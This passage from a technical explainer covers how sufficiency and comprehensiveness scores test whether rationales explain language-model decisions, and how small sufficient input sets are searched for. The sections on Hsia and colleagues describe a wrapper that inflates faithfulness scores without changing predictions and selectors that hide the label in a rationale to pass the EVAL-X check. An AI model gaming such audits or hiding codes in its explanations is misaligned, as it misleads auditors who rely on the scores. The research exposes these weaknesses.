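Human rationales usually contain enough evidence for the answer, but not all of it. Someone who has found one clearly negative sentence in a film review has little reason to mark the others. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for some of the test data, with doctors marking the clinical trials. They measured agreement between annotators on six datasets and found it substantial or better, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.62 and 0.85.

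Many explanation methods give every word an importance score and don't select a set, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words to use. ERASER offers two solutions. One takes as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results:

average comprehensiveness = (1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σ [m(x) − m(x \ r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

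Here |B| is 5, the number of lengths, and r_k is the rationale at the k-th length, starting from an empty one. For sufficiency, m(r_k) replaces m(x \ r_k). The average is called the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. It avoids an arbitrary choice of length, but a good average doesn't show that any particular short rationale is sufficient.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of a text, had an average sufficiency score of 0.09, against 0.33 for random words. On FEVER, ranking words by the model's attention scored 0.12, the same as random. Without the random score, 0.12 would look like a good result. Attention often agreed better with the human markings than LIME did, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness score on all seven datasets, so the most plausible rationales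 were not always the most faithful by these measures.

### Human rationales can score badly

Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often don't score well, although they should if they are the gold standard. Across the six datasets they tested, four of them from ERASER, the scores also depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa was the most accurate of their four types of model, but on five of the six datasets the human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with much simpler models.

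Their examples show several ways for this to happen:

- To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked evidence of the release but left out the album's title. The rationale was almost useless to the model by itself.
- An abusive comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked one. The model was fully confident on the marked words alone, but removing them lowered its confidence by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there.
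- "Sits" and "laying" are enough for a person to see that two descriptions of a man contradict each other. The model needed more of the text.
- For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the annotator marked nothing. This empty rationale scored 0.971 on the scale where 1 is best, because the model assumes that a blank comment is harmless.

The annotator made a mistake in the first two cases. In the third, the model had not learned what a person would expect it to know, and in the last, the score mostly reflects the model's default answer. Normalising fixes the last problem by measuring how much a rationale adds over an empty input. After normalising, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input.

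A model can also lose confidence without losing accuracy. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident but more accurate when given only the human rationales, presumably because the rest of the passage had led it to some wrong answers. A bad sufficiency score shows that the model uses more than the rationale, which may be a fault in the model.

Neither score shows whether a rationale contains unnecessary words, so Carton and colleagues proposed deleting random words from it, a few more each time, and recomputing both scores. If the model stays confident on the remaining words, the deleted ones were either redundant or irrelevant. Comprehensiveness helps distinguish the two because the deleted words go back into the rest of the text, where redundant evidence can restore the model's confidence but irrelevant words cannot. Human rationales for film reviews were highly redundant. Those for MultiRC,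 where each answer depends on several sentences, quickly became less useful to the model as words were deleted.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's scores can improve greatly while its predictions and explanations stay the same. They put a trained classifier inside a wrapper that uses a BERT model to detect whether an input is a complete text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. For the last two, the detector also identifies which label the rationale belongs to, so a task with two labels has five cases.

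To train the detector, the researchers gave it all three versions of every training text. This is an easy task, because the top 10% of the words in a review look nothing like a review. The wrapper then treats each kind of input differently:

1. It passes a complete text to the original classifier, which makes its usual prediction.
2. If it detects a rationale for "positive", it reports 100% confidence in "positive".
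3. If it detects a text that has lost its rationale for "positive", it reports 0% confidence in "positive" and puts all its confidence in another label.

The table shows the results on film reviews for four ways of choosing the rationale. Integrated gradients is one of the gradient-based methods.

| Rationale chosen by | Comprehensiveness score, before → after | Sufficiency score, before → after |
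|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. Randomly chosen words had better scores with the wrapper than any real method had without it. Sufficiency improved little because the original classifier was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the rationale. It was 78% confident when it saw everything else, which left far more room to raise comprehensiveness. The detector's mistakes lowered the F1 score on MultiRC by about one point at most.

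A perfect wrapper around the payment model would give every rationale, even {D}, the worst in the table of payment scores, a sufficiency score of −0.12 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.88.

Hsia and colleagues were thinking of researchers competing on a benchmark, who might build such a wrapper to cheat. A company facing an audit has a similar motive if it knows which scores the auditor will use. The result also matters when nobody cheats, because two systems can behave identically on every real document and still have opposite scores. The scores depend on how a system reacts to fragments it may never receive in use. This is the out-of-distribution problem again, and an adversary can exploit it. Training a model on reduced inputs, as Hase and colleagues suggest, is no defence if the company being audited controls the training.

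### Rationales that pass on the label

The wrapper works on systems that explain a finished classifier. Systems that select a rationale first and then predict from it alone have a different weakness, because the selector reads the whole text and can work out the answer and encode it in the rationale. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that outputs a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictor would be right every time and the rationale would be perfectly sufficient for it, but a reader would learn nothing from it about why a review is positive or negative.

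The EVAL-X test is meant to catch such codes. It uses a separate evaluator, trained to predict the correct labels of texts with random words masked. The evaluator then predicts the label from the rationale alone. Because it has never learned the private code, it should not be able to infer the label from a full stop, and its accuracy should fall well below that of the original system.

Hsia and colleagues beat the test by selecting words that act as a code the evaluator can read. In one version, the selector gets the classifier's prediction, then picks the words in the text that were most typical of that label, compared with the other label, in the training data. It uses no other information about the classifier. With 10 words per film review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. This passed the test because the researchers counted only a drop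 of more than 10% as detection. With 100 words, the two were almost equally accurate.

Their other version queries the evaluator directly and picks any single word that leads it to the desired label. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly, even though the word may be meaningless to a reader. Without access to the evaluator, the researchers trained four imitations of it and chose words by majority vote. This method passed on both of the test's measures with 50 or more words.

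EVAL-X can show that a rationale contains evidence for the label, but not that this evidence led to the prediction. For example, a method that picks words because they are typical of a label might highlight "superb" in a positive review. That might look convincing, but the method would highlight the same words if the classifier had predicted "positive" for a quite different reason.

### Making the comparison fairer

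More recent work has tried to repair the scores. One problem is that their possible range differs between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two small formulas that each take four yes-or-no inputs, all set to yes:

- OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)
- AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

When the inputs are removed one at a time, the average drop in output over the four steps ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model, depending on the order of removal. The worst possible ranking for the AND model therefore has a better comprehensiveness score than the best possible ranking for the OR model. This is because every input to the OR model has a backup, so removing the first one doesn't change the output.

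The highest achievable score also differs between real models. On one dataset, it averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that compared such scores across models, and they warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest possible averages for each model and input, and rescale the score so that these become 0 and 1. If a tester removes the payment sentences in the order A, B, C, D, the drops in confidence are 0.61, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.76, which gives an average comprehensiveness score of 0.76. Removing them in the opposite order gives the average sufficiency score, 0.19. No other order does better on either score, so they rescale to the best possible values, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

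Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. Rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. But for a single model and input, it cannot change which of two rankings is better, because both are rescaled the same way.

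Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also favour methods that keep more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this in a "soft" version of the two scores, which treats each word's importance as its probability of being kept. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, one method kept 8 words on average, several kept about 20, and random importance scores kept 80. The random scores ranked second of eight on sufficiency (higher is better in this version) because they kept so many words.

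Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's importance values to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose a method assigns importances of 0.81, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09 to the payment sentences, which keeps 41% of them on average. Raising each value to the power 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which keeps 60%. The tester adjusts every other method to 60% as well, then repeats the comparison at other percentages.

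When the amount of text was held equal, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. But most methods beat random only when more than half of the words remained, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a small sufficient set from such a ranking. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the rankings put the wrong words at the top or the models needed more context. Their test also blanks out words inside the model, so an auditor without access to the model's internals can't run it.

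Others have begun to apply the scores to free text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) hold the model's response fixed, replace parts of the prompt, and measure how much the response's score falls. This score is often the logarithm of the response's probability. Results on a logarithmic scale are not comparable with ERASER's. For example, the comprehensiveness score of {A} would be 1.19 instead of 0.61.

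### A random control in a clinical study

The simplest fix is to compare a rationale with random sets of the same size, as ICE does. Palacios and colleagues did this for Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure in young people with diabetes. Cedar lists the values from the patient's record that support each prediction. The researchers audited 70 predictions for type 2 diabetes, with about 29 cited values each.

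They report a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.08, which would be a strange pair under ERASER's definitions, but they define both measures differently. The 0.95 means that Cedar's predicted probability changed by only 0.05 on average when it received just the cited values. For comprehensiveness, they removed the cited values one at a time, because removing all 29 would have left little of the record. The 0.08 is the share of values whose removal changed the probability by at least 0.10. Few values were therefore decisive alone, but the score does not measure how much they mattered together.

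To measure that, the researchers removed the ten most important cited values at once, which changed the probability by 0.32 on average. Removing ten random values changed it by 0.065. This is the most convincing result of the audit, because the number of missing values cannot explain the fivefold difference. The 0.95 has no such random control, and another selection of 29 values might also have come close, since most of the record seems to have had little effect on the prediction.

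Two specialists then read Cedar's cited evidence and reasoning in 63 cases, chosen to include many wrong predictions. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar got wrong, at least one specialist reached the same wrong answer. Both specialists co-wrote the study, but the result is unfavorable to Cedar. The cited values did affect the predictions and the reasoning persuaded experts, but neither helped them notice the errors.

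## Searching for a small sufficient set

A tester can check every subset of the payment description in sixteen runs of the model. A text of 100 sentences has 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, so checking them all is impossible. Checking only the sets of one, two or three sentences would take 166,750 runs, or about two days at one run per second, but including sets of four would add another 3.9 million runs. With a budget of about 1,000 runs per explanation, Hase and colleagues could check every subset only for texts of roughly ten tokens.

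*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* proves that finding the smallest sufficient set for a common type of neural network is NP-complete, even when the removal rule just swaps in fixed values. No known algorithm therefore solves the problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for an input of n units and any ε above zero, even though such a guarantee would be barely better than returning the whole text.

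These are worst-case results, and many real inputs are easier. In practice, people search for a fairly small set instead of the smallest one.

### Removing the least useful unit first

Carter and colleagues call their sets *sufficient input subsets*, or SIS, and find them by backward selection. The search starts with the whole input, tries removing each unit in turn, and discards the one whose removal leaves the model's confidence highest. It repeats this until no units remain, then puts them back, last discarded first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

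The table shows the search on the payment description.

| Sentences left | Confidence without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Search discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.98 | D |
| A, B, C | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | B (tied with C) |
| A, C | 0.38 | – | 0.73 | – | C |
| A | 0.12 | – | – | – | A |

The search discards A last, so it puts A back first. The model's confidence is then 0.73, above the threshold of 0.5, so the first set is {A}.

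The search then removes A from the original description and tests the rest, but it stops there because D keeps the confidence at 0.27. Without D, a second round would also have returned {B, C}.

There may be an SIS outside the collection of sets, although Carter and colleagues describe the collection as complete. The stopping rule shows only that the remaining units don't produce the decision when they are all present, and some of them might still do so without the others. A tester can look for such a set by running one more round. Starting from B, C and D, backward selection discards D first and ends up with {B, C}. This takes six more runs of the model, which seems worthwhile for finding a second set that produces a flag.

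For n units, one round takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 runs, or n(n + 1)/2. That is 10 runs for the payment description, 5,050 for 100 units and about 125,000 for 500. The runs within each step are independent, so they can happen at the same time with enough hardware.

The search guarantees that each set it returns is 1-minimal and that the model no longer makes the decision once the tester removes all the sets. Carter and colleagues prove that each set is also fully minimal for models that add up points, as the payment model does. If the model would make the decision even on an uninformative input, the search returns nothing, because no particular part of the input is responsible.

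The method was tested on neural networks that predict beer ratings from written reviews. One review contained three separate sets of words that were each enough for a high aroma rating. When other explanation methods were limited to the same number of words, the words they selected often failed to preserve the rating. When those methods could add words until the rating held, their selections became much longer.

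Sets of words that were sufficient for one network were usually insufficient for another trained on the same task. One network gave high aroma ratings based on general praise such as "very nice", while the other relied more on combinations of words about the aroma itself. Relying on general praise is the kind of fault an overseer would want to find, and it is hard to see from ratings alone.

### Growing a rule from nothing

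Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with an empty rule and adds one unit at a time. It also replaces the other units with random substitutes, so each candidate rule R has two properties:

precision(R) = the probability that the decision stays the same, given that the input contains R

coverage(R) = the probability that a random input contains R

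An *anchor* is a rule whose precision exceeds a chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The more general term is *δ-sufficient set*, a set that preserves the decision with probability at least δ when the tester draws the other units from a stated distribution. If several rules qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best because it applies to the most inputs.

In the company where the director's approval is rare, B, C and D each appear in 10% of payments. Suppose that A does too, independently of the others. The search first compares the four single sentences. {A} has a precision of 92%, {B} and {C} have 18% each, and {D} has 2%. {A} is the best but falls short of 95%, so the search tries adding a second sentence to it. {A, B} and {A, C} both have a precision of 100%, and the search returns one of them.

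Adding B to {A} reduces coverage from 10% of payments to 1%. If the company accepted a precision of 90%, the search would have stopped at {A}. The search would not find {B, C} at either precision level, because it only considers rules that extend the best single sentence.

In practice, the tester has to estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on samples. To save runs, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step, the algorithm samples the candidate with the best average so far and whichever other candidate might still turn out to be better. It stops comparing them when the first is clearly better or the difference is too small to matter. It then keeps sampling the chosen candidate until it is confident that the precision is above or below the required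 level.

This can still take many runs. Even if a rule never fails, a tester needs 59 samples to be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 0.95. If the true precision is 0.96, the tester needs about 2,700 samples to have a good chance of confirming that it is above 0.95. For a 100-word text, there are also 100 candidates to compare in the first step alone.

Growing a rule one unit at a time can also miss units that matter only in combination. Neither "not" nor "bad" suggests a positive review by itself, so a search that looks at single words may not start with either. Carter and colleagues chose backward selection because it always tests units alongside the others that remain. Anchors uses *beam search* to reduce this problem, extending several promising rules at each step instead of one, as described in the documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library.

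Anchors guarantees with high probability that the rule's precision is above the chosen level for the tester's distribution of substitutes, but it does not guarantee that every unit in the rule is necessary.

Short anchors can expose strange behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images. For a photo of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was featured in the picture.

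### Trying many sets of a fixed size

*Parallel local search*, which Hase and colleagues developed, fixes the size of the set in advance and looks for the set of that size with the best sufficiency score. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of the permitted size and score it.
2. Choose a similar set that the search has not tried yet, and score that.
3. Move to the new set if its score is better, and otherwise stay put.
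4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Ten such searches run in parallel from different starting points, because a single search can get stuck at a set that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. The ten searches usually shared a limit of 1,000 runs of the model, or about 100 each.

Hase and colleagues gave the other methods the same budget and compared them on six datasets. The table shows ERASER sufficiency scores for ordinary BERT models on five of these, in percentage points, averaged over sets containing 5% to 50% of the tokens. Lower scores are better. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best.

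| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | 11.9 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 12.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | 7.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | 6.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | 5.4 | −7.4 | −10.2 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. More surprisingly, random search beat LIME and Anchors on all five datasets. Random search directly optimises the score in the table, unlike those two methods, so the choice of test explains part of the result. Still, anyone proposing a new search method should have to show that it beats random search with the same number of runs.

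Parallel local search doesn't guarantee that the set it finds is sufficient or minimal. With a set size of two, its best result for the payment description would be {A, B} or {A, C}, which both contain an unnecessary sentence. A tester who wants a small sufficient set can start with a size of one and increase it until the search finds a set that preserves the decision.

A strong search is also better at finding sets that are sufficient for the wrong reasons. Some of the best-scoring fragments may score well because the model behaves oddly on broken text. A related procedure, input reduction, can cut a text down to a few meaningless words without changing the prediction.

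### Delta debugging

Long before language models, software engineers had a similar problem: when a program crashed on a large file, they wanted the smallest part of the file that still caused the crash. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed *delta debugging* for this problem, and its standard algorithm is *ddmin*. The algorithm needs only a yes-or-no test, so it can also work with language models, where the test is whether the decision stays the same.

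The main idea is to discard large chunks before trying small ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, describe these steps:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each half alone. If one preserves the decision, discard the other and start again with what is left.
2. If neither does, try removing one chunk at a time and keeping the rest. If the decision holds, discard that chunk.
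3. If nothing works, halve the size of the chunks and repeat.
4. Stop when the chunks are single units and removing any one of them loses the decision.

On the payment description, ddmin first tests A and B together. The confidence is 0.92, so ddmin discards C and D. It then tests A alone, gets 0.73 and returns {A} after two tests.

The result depends on the order of the sentences. If the order is B, C, A, D, the first half is B and C, which together reach 0.73, so ddmin discards A (the missing purchase order) and D (the director's approval). B and C each reach only 0.38 alone, so ddmin returns {B, C}.

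Of the 24 possible orders, 16 lead to {A} and 8 lead to {B, C}. A single run of ddmin doesn't reveal that another set exists, but a tester can look for one by shuffling the units and running the search again. This works even with D in the description, although D's presence made SIS stop early. The shuffling should change only the order in which ddmin groups the units, because moving sentences in the text itself could affect the model.

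The number of tests ddmin needs depends on how the necessary units are spread through the input. If a few neighbouring units are enough, ddmin can discard half the input at a time and finish quickly. If the necessary units are scattered, it has to remove small chunks, and each successful removal can require retesting the others. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of units, as it does for SIS.

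Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which an eight-line program crashes on its last line, which uses a variable called c. One of the first five lines sets c to 3, and the seventh line replaces this value with the result of a longer calculation. After 30 tests, ddmin had removed only the line that sets c to 3. The seven remaining lines are a minimal set because each contributes to the later calculation or the crash, but they are far from the smallest set. Judging from the program, the line that sets c to 3 and the line that crashes should have been enough, but ddmin never tested that pair.

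### When removing text makes the model more confident

Claims of minimality often rest on the assumption that the test is *monotone*, meaning that adding more of the input to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If this is true, any 1-minimal set is also minimal. Suppose a 1-minimal set contained a smaller sufficient set. Adding back all but one of the missing units would keep the smaller set sufficient, so that one unit could have been removed from the original set without losing the decision, which contradicts 1-minimality.

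Language models don't satisfy this assumption. In the payment example, adding D to {A} removes the flag, and real texts also contain evidence on both sides. The negative scores in the table above mean that models were on average more confident with at least half of the text removed, by almost 21 percentage points for Evidence Inference.

A 1-minimal set can then contain a much smaller sufficient set. For example, a different screener might approve a payment to a well-known supplier unless the description gives the invoice amount or the purchase order amount but not both. If the description has one sentence saying that the supplier is well known and one sentence for each amount, removing any one of the three loses the approval. The three sentences therefore form a 1-minimal set, even though the sentence about the supplier would be enough by itself.

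This is why backward selection in SIS continues until nothing is left. If it stopped as soon as the decision changed, it would return all three sentences. By continuing, it can also remove the second amount and find that the model's confidence recovers. It can still miss a smaller set that includes a unit it has already removed.

If the search returns a small set, a tester can check whether it is truly minimal by testing every proper subset. A set of k units has 2^k − 1 proper subsets, including the empty one. That is 7 for three units and 31 for five, so the check often takes less work than the search did. A set of 20 units has about a million, so the tester should claim only 1-minimality.

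Some faster searches don't guarantee even 1-minimality. ProbDD, a variant of delta debugging, estimates how likely each unit is to be necessary and removes groups of units that seem unlikely to matter. It skips many of the tests that slow ddmin down. Zhang and colleagues found that it was faster but could leave in units that can be removed individually. 1-minimality can be restored with a final pass that tries removing each remaining unit and repeats after every success.

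### Delta debugging on language models

Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, used the method at Amazon Web Services to find which parts of a long prompt caused a wrong answer. To shorten the search, they wrap each sentence or paragraph in an identifying code, called a *semantic marker*, and instruct the model to cite the codes of the passages it uses in its reasoning. They compute each code from the text it labels, so a program can check whether the model quoted the passage accurately. They then apply delta debugging only to the cited passages.

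The model's answers vary between runs, so each subset is tested several times. A subset counts as causing the error only if the error appears in more than a fixed number of those runs.

One of their systems compared signed contracts with data that analysts had entered by hand. It kept reporting that account numbers differed when they were the same. The model cited 21 of the 502 marked paragraphs in the input. Delta debugging reduced these to three in 28 runs: an instruction, a passage from the contract and the matching data entry. The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to match strictly and did not allow for hyphens. The developers corrected it and the error disappeared.

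To check that the citations were meaningful, Zhu and colleagues had 11 models answer questions about an invented family, using a text that described how its members were related. When the models received only the passages they had cited, all 11 answered every question correctly. When the researchers removed only those passages, ten of the models answered at most 5% correctly. Llama 4 Maverick answered 23% correctly by using a longer chain of relationships that led to the same answer, which is a natural case of overdetermination.

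The family was invented, so the models could find the answers only in the text, which makes honest citation easy in this task. A payment screener, by contrast, might be influenced by the supplier's country without mentioning it, and the search would never test a passage that the model had not cited. This is a real risk, because Zeng and colleagues found that models often fail to predict how edits to a prompt will affect their answers.

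The checks from the family experiment can miss the omission. Suppose the payment model cites only B and C as its reasons for a flag. Both checks succeed, because B and C together are sufficient and A and D together are not. Delta debugging on the cited sentences then returns {B, C}, and nobody learns that the missing purchase order was also sufficient.

Zhu and colleagues' test of a subset may also be weaker than deleting the other passages. They begin the model's response with a list of references that contains only the chosen passages, and let the model continue. If the full document is still in the prompt, the model can read the other passages too. Asking for citations also changes the prompt, which might change the behaviour under investigation. These problems are minor for an engineer fixing a bug, who can test whether the fix works. An auditor usually has no such test and should repeat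 the search on the original prompt, with the other passages deleted.

Delta debugging can also show which parts of a prompt a model needs to do a task. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied it to *few-shot examples*, which are worked examples in a prompt that show the model what to produce. Their prompt showed models how to turn descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas. The search kept a deletion only if the shortened prompt produced the same formulas as the original on two test inputs, and did so again in a second run.

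On average, 65% of the characters in the examples were unnecessary for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. This share ranged from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. The labels and logical structure mostly remained, while the notes explaining how one example related to the next were removed.

The shortened prompts did not always work for other models. At a sampling temperature of zero, which makes outputs as predictable as possible, Qwen-2.5-32B's version produced no valid output from any of the other five models. A set that is sufficient for one model may therefore be of little use for understanding another, and an auditor should repeat the search when a company replaces its model. Even with their own shortened prompts, only four of the six models matched the original output in all ten fresh runs at temperature zero. The study used a single prompt and two test inputs,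 so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*, ran a much larger test on *skills*, which are files of instructions that a coding agent loads when needed. The agent uses each skill's short description to choose one for a request. The researchers split these descriptions into clauses and used ddmin to find a small set of clauses that still led a model to choose the right skill. The other options included four similar skills and a decoy written to be easily confused with the right one. Across 600 skills, this shortened the descriptions by 48% on average.

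They then tried the shortened descriptions in a real agent, Claude Code. Of the 600 skills, 64 did not load even with their original descriptions. Of the other 536, 252 worked with the shortened version, 245 needed some deleted clauses restored, and 39 needed the full original. More than half of the descriptions that passed the simulated test therefore failed in real use. Some of these failures may have come from a rewriting step after ddmin, which made the remaining clauses shorter and more fluent. The simulated test also offered the model only six skills, under conditions that differed from the agent's.

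Gao and colleagues say that ddmin takes roughly n log n tests and that its results are fully minimal. This assumes that the test is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when more of the input is added. The test may not be monotone when a model chooses between skills, because an extra clause can make one skill's description resemble another's.

### Training a model to name its sufficient part

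All these searches require running the model many times for each decision. A *select-then-predict* model, such as the one Lei and colleagues built for beer reviews, avoids the search by choosing its rationale before it predicts, which makes the rationale sufficient by design.

The selected words may not be a minimal set, though, because the selecting network can include some that the predicting network doesn't need. Hase and colleagues, drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg, also warn that a system might in effect make the decision before it selects the words, and in the extreme case encode the label in its selection. A reader would then mistake words picked to fit the decision for the reasons behind it.

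*Sufficient subset training*, the method that *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* introduces, lets the model use the whole text for its prediction and adds the sufficient set as a second output. During training, each example goes through the model twice:

1. The model reads the full text. It outputs a prediction and a score from 0 to 1 for each token.
2. The tokens that score at least 0.5 form the set. The training program masks the others or replaces them with random tokens.
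3. The model reads this reduced text and makes a second prediction.

The training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the full text. L_faith penalises the model when its second prediction differs from its first, which encourages sufficient sets. Without this term, the model could keep no tokens at all. L_card is the sum of the token scores and encourages small sets, since the model could otherwise keep every token. The numbers λ and ξ set the balance between the three terms. The researchers fixed λ at 1 for their image models and adjusted only ξ.

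They trained BERT models on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, and compared the sets with those that Anchors and SIS found for ordinary BERT models. In the table, "preserved" is the share of test inputs for which the set was still enough for the same prediction.

| Method | Rest of the text | IMDB: tokens kept | IMDB: preserved | SNLI: tokens kept | SNLI: preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | masked | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10.0% | 40.2% |
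| SIS | masked | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Sufficient subset training | masked | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| Anchors | random tokens | 1.1% | 89.1% | 10.0% | 35.2% |
| SIS | random tokens | 22.6% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Sufficient subset training | random tokens | 49.7% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 95.4% |

The trained models' clearest advantage is speed. They produced a set in about a millisecond, while SIS took 15 seconds on average for a film review and 23 seconds for an SNLI example. Anchors did not finish within ten minutes on 20% of the reviews.

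The evidence that the trained models find better sets is weaker. On masked film reviews, SIS did almost as well as they did with less text. On SNLI the trained models did far better, but their sets were at least three times as large. The low SNLI score for SIS is odd, because SIS returns only sets that pass its own test. The final check might have used a different removal rule or threshold.

With random tokens, the trained models kept about half of the text, which is too much to be a useful explanation. The method itself may partly account for this figure. In a separate experiment on images of handwritten digits, the researchers reduced the size penalty ξ almost to zero, and the sets settled at 50% of the input. They attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which selects an arbitrary half of the input before training begins. Comparing the sets found in the texts with random halves would help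 show whether the same thing happened there.

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both text datasets. As with select-then-predict models, only those who train the model can use the method. It may also be vulnerable to hidden codes, as those models are, because training rewards the model for repeating its first answer no matter which tokens it selected.

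## Proving that a set is sufficient

A search that deletes the other units, or replaces them with random substitutes, tests a set in only some of the contexts where it could appear. For example, {A} is enough to keep the decision when all the other units are deleted, but not when D is restored. To prove that a set is sufficient, one must show that the decision would stay the same whatever the rest of the input contained.

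Logicians call a set of input values with this guarantee an *implicant* of the decision, and a *prime* implicant if none of its proper subsets has the guarantee too. A prime-implicant explanation is a prime implicant whose values all occur in the input in question. With f as the model, x as the input and S as the set, the guarantee is:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

The expression in brackets stands for an input that takes the units in S from x and all the others from z.

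A condition can guarantee a decision without explaining a particular case of it. The payment model flags every payment whose description contains sentence A and lacks sentence D, so "A present, D absent" is a prime implicant of a flag. But it can't explain the flag in the example, because that payment's description contains D.

### Removed, or free to vary

Suppose each free sentence in the payment description can be present or absent, and no other text can appear. The table compares the deletion test with the stricter one.

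| Sentences fixed | Flagged with the rest removed? | Combinations of the rest that give a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 7 of 8 |
| B, C | yes | 3 of 4 |
| A, D | no | 3 of 4 |
| A, B | yes | 4 of 4 |
| A, C | yes | 4 of 4 |
| B, C, D | no | 1 of 2 |

{A} is not sufficient, but only because the flag disappears when A and D are present without B or C. {B, C} is not sufficient because the flag disappears when D is present and A is absent. {A, B} guarantees the flag because it adds 4.5 points and D can subtract only 2, which leaves at least 2.5. {A, C} also guarantees the flag. These two sets are the only prime-implicant explanations of the flag.

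An auditor learns more from them than from {A}. The missing purchase order can produce a flag, but together with the recent registration, it produces one even if the finance director has approved the payment.

### Freeing one unit at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a simple algorithm for finding one such explanation:

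1. Fix every unit at its value in the input.
2. Pick a unit and ask a solver whether the decision could change if this unit and all the units freed so far took any values.
3. If it could not, free the unit. Otherwise, keep it fixed.
4. Go on to the next unit until each has had one turn.

In the payment example, A is checked first and must stay, because B, C and D give no flag without it. B can go, since A, C and D give a flag with or without it. C must then stay, because freeing it as well would allow A and D to occur alone, which gives no flag. D can go. The result after four checks is {A, C}, but checking C before B would have given {A, B}.

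One pass is enough because this test, unlike the deletion test, is monotone. Fixing more units can only rule out possible inputs, so a set that guarantees the decision still does when units are added to it. If the tester could not free A while B, C and D were all fixed, it cannot free A later with fewer units fixed. For the same reason, every 1-minimal set is fully minimal under this test.

The solver's task is hard because a neural network with numerical inputs allows infinitely many combinations, whereas four sentences allow at most sixteen. The solver can't try them all, so it has to work from the network's formula. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write this as linear equations with one on/off variable per neuron, add the condition that the decision changes, and have the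 solver look for a solution. If none exists, the unit being tested does not need to be held fixed.

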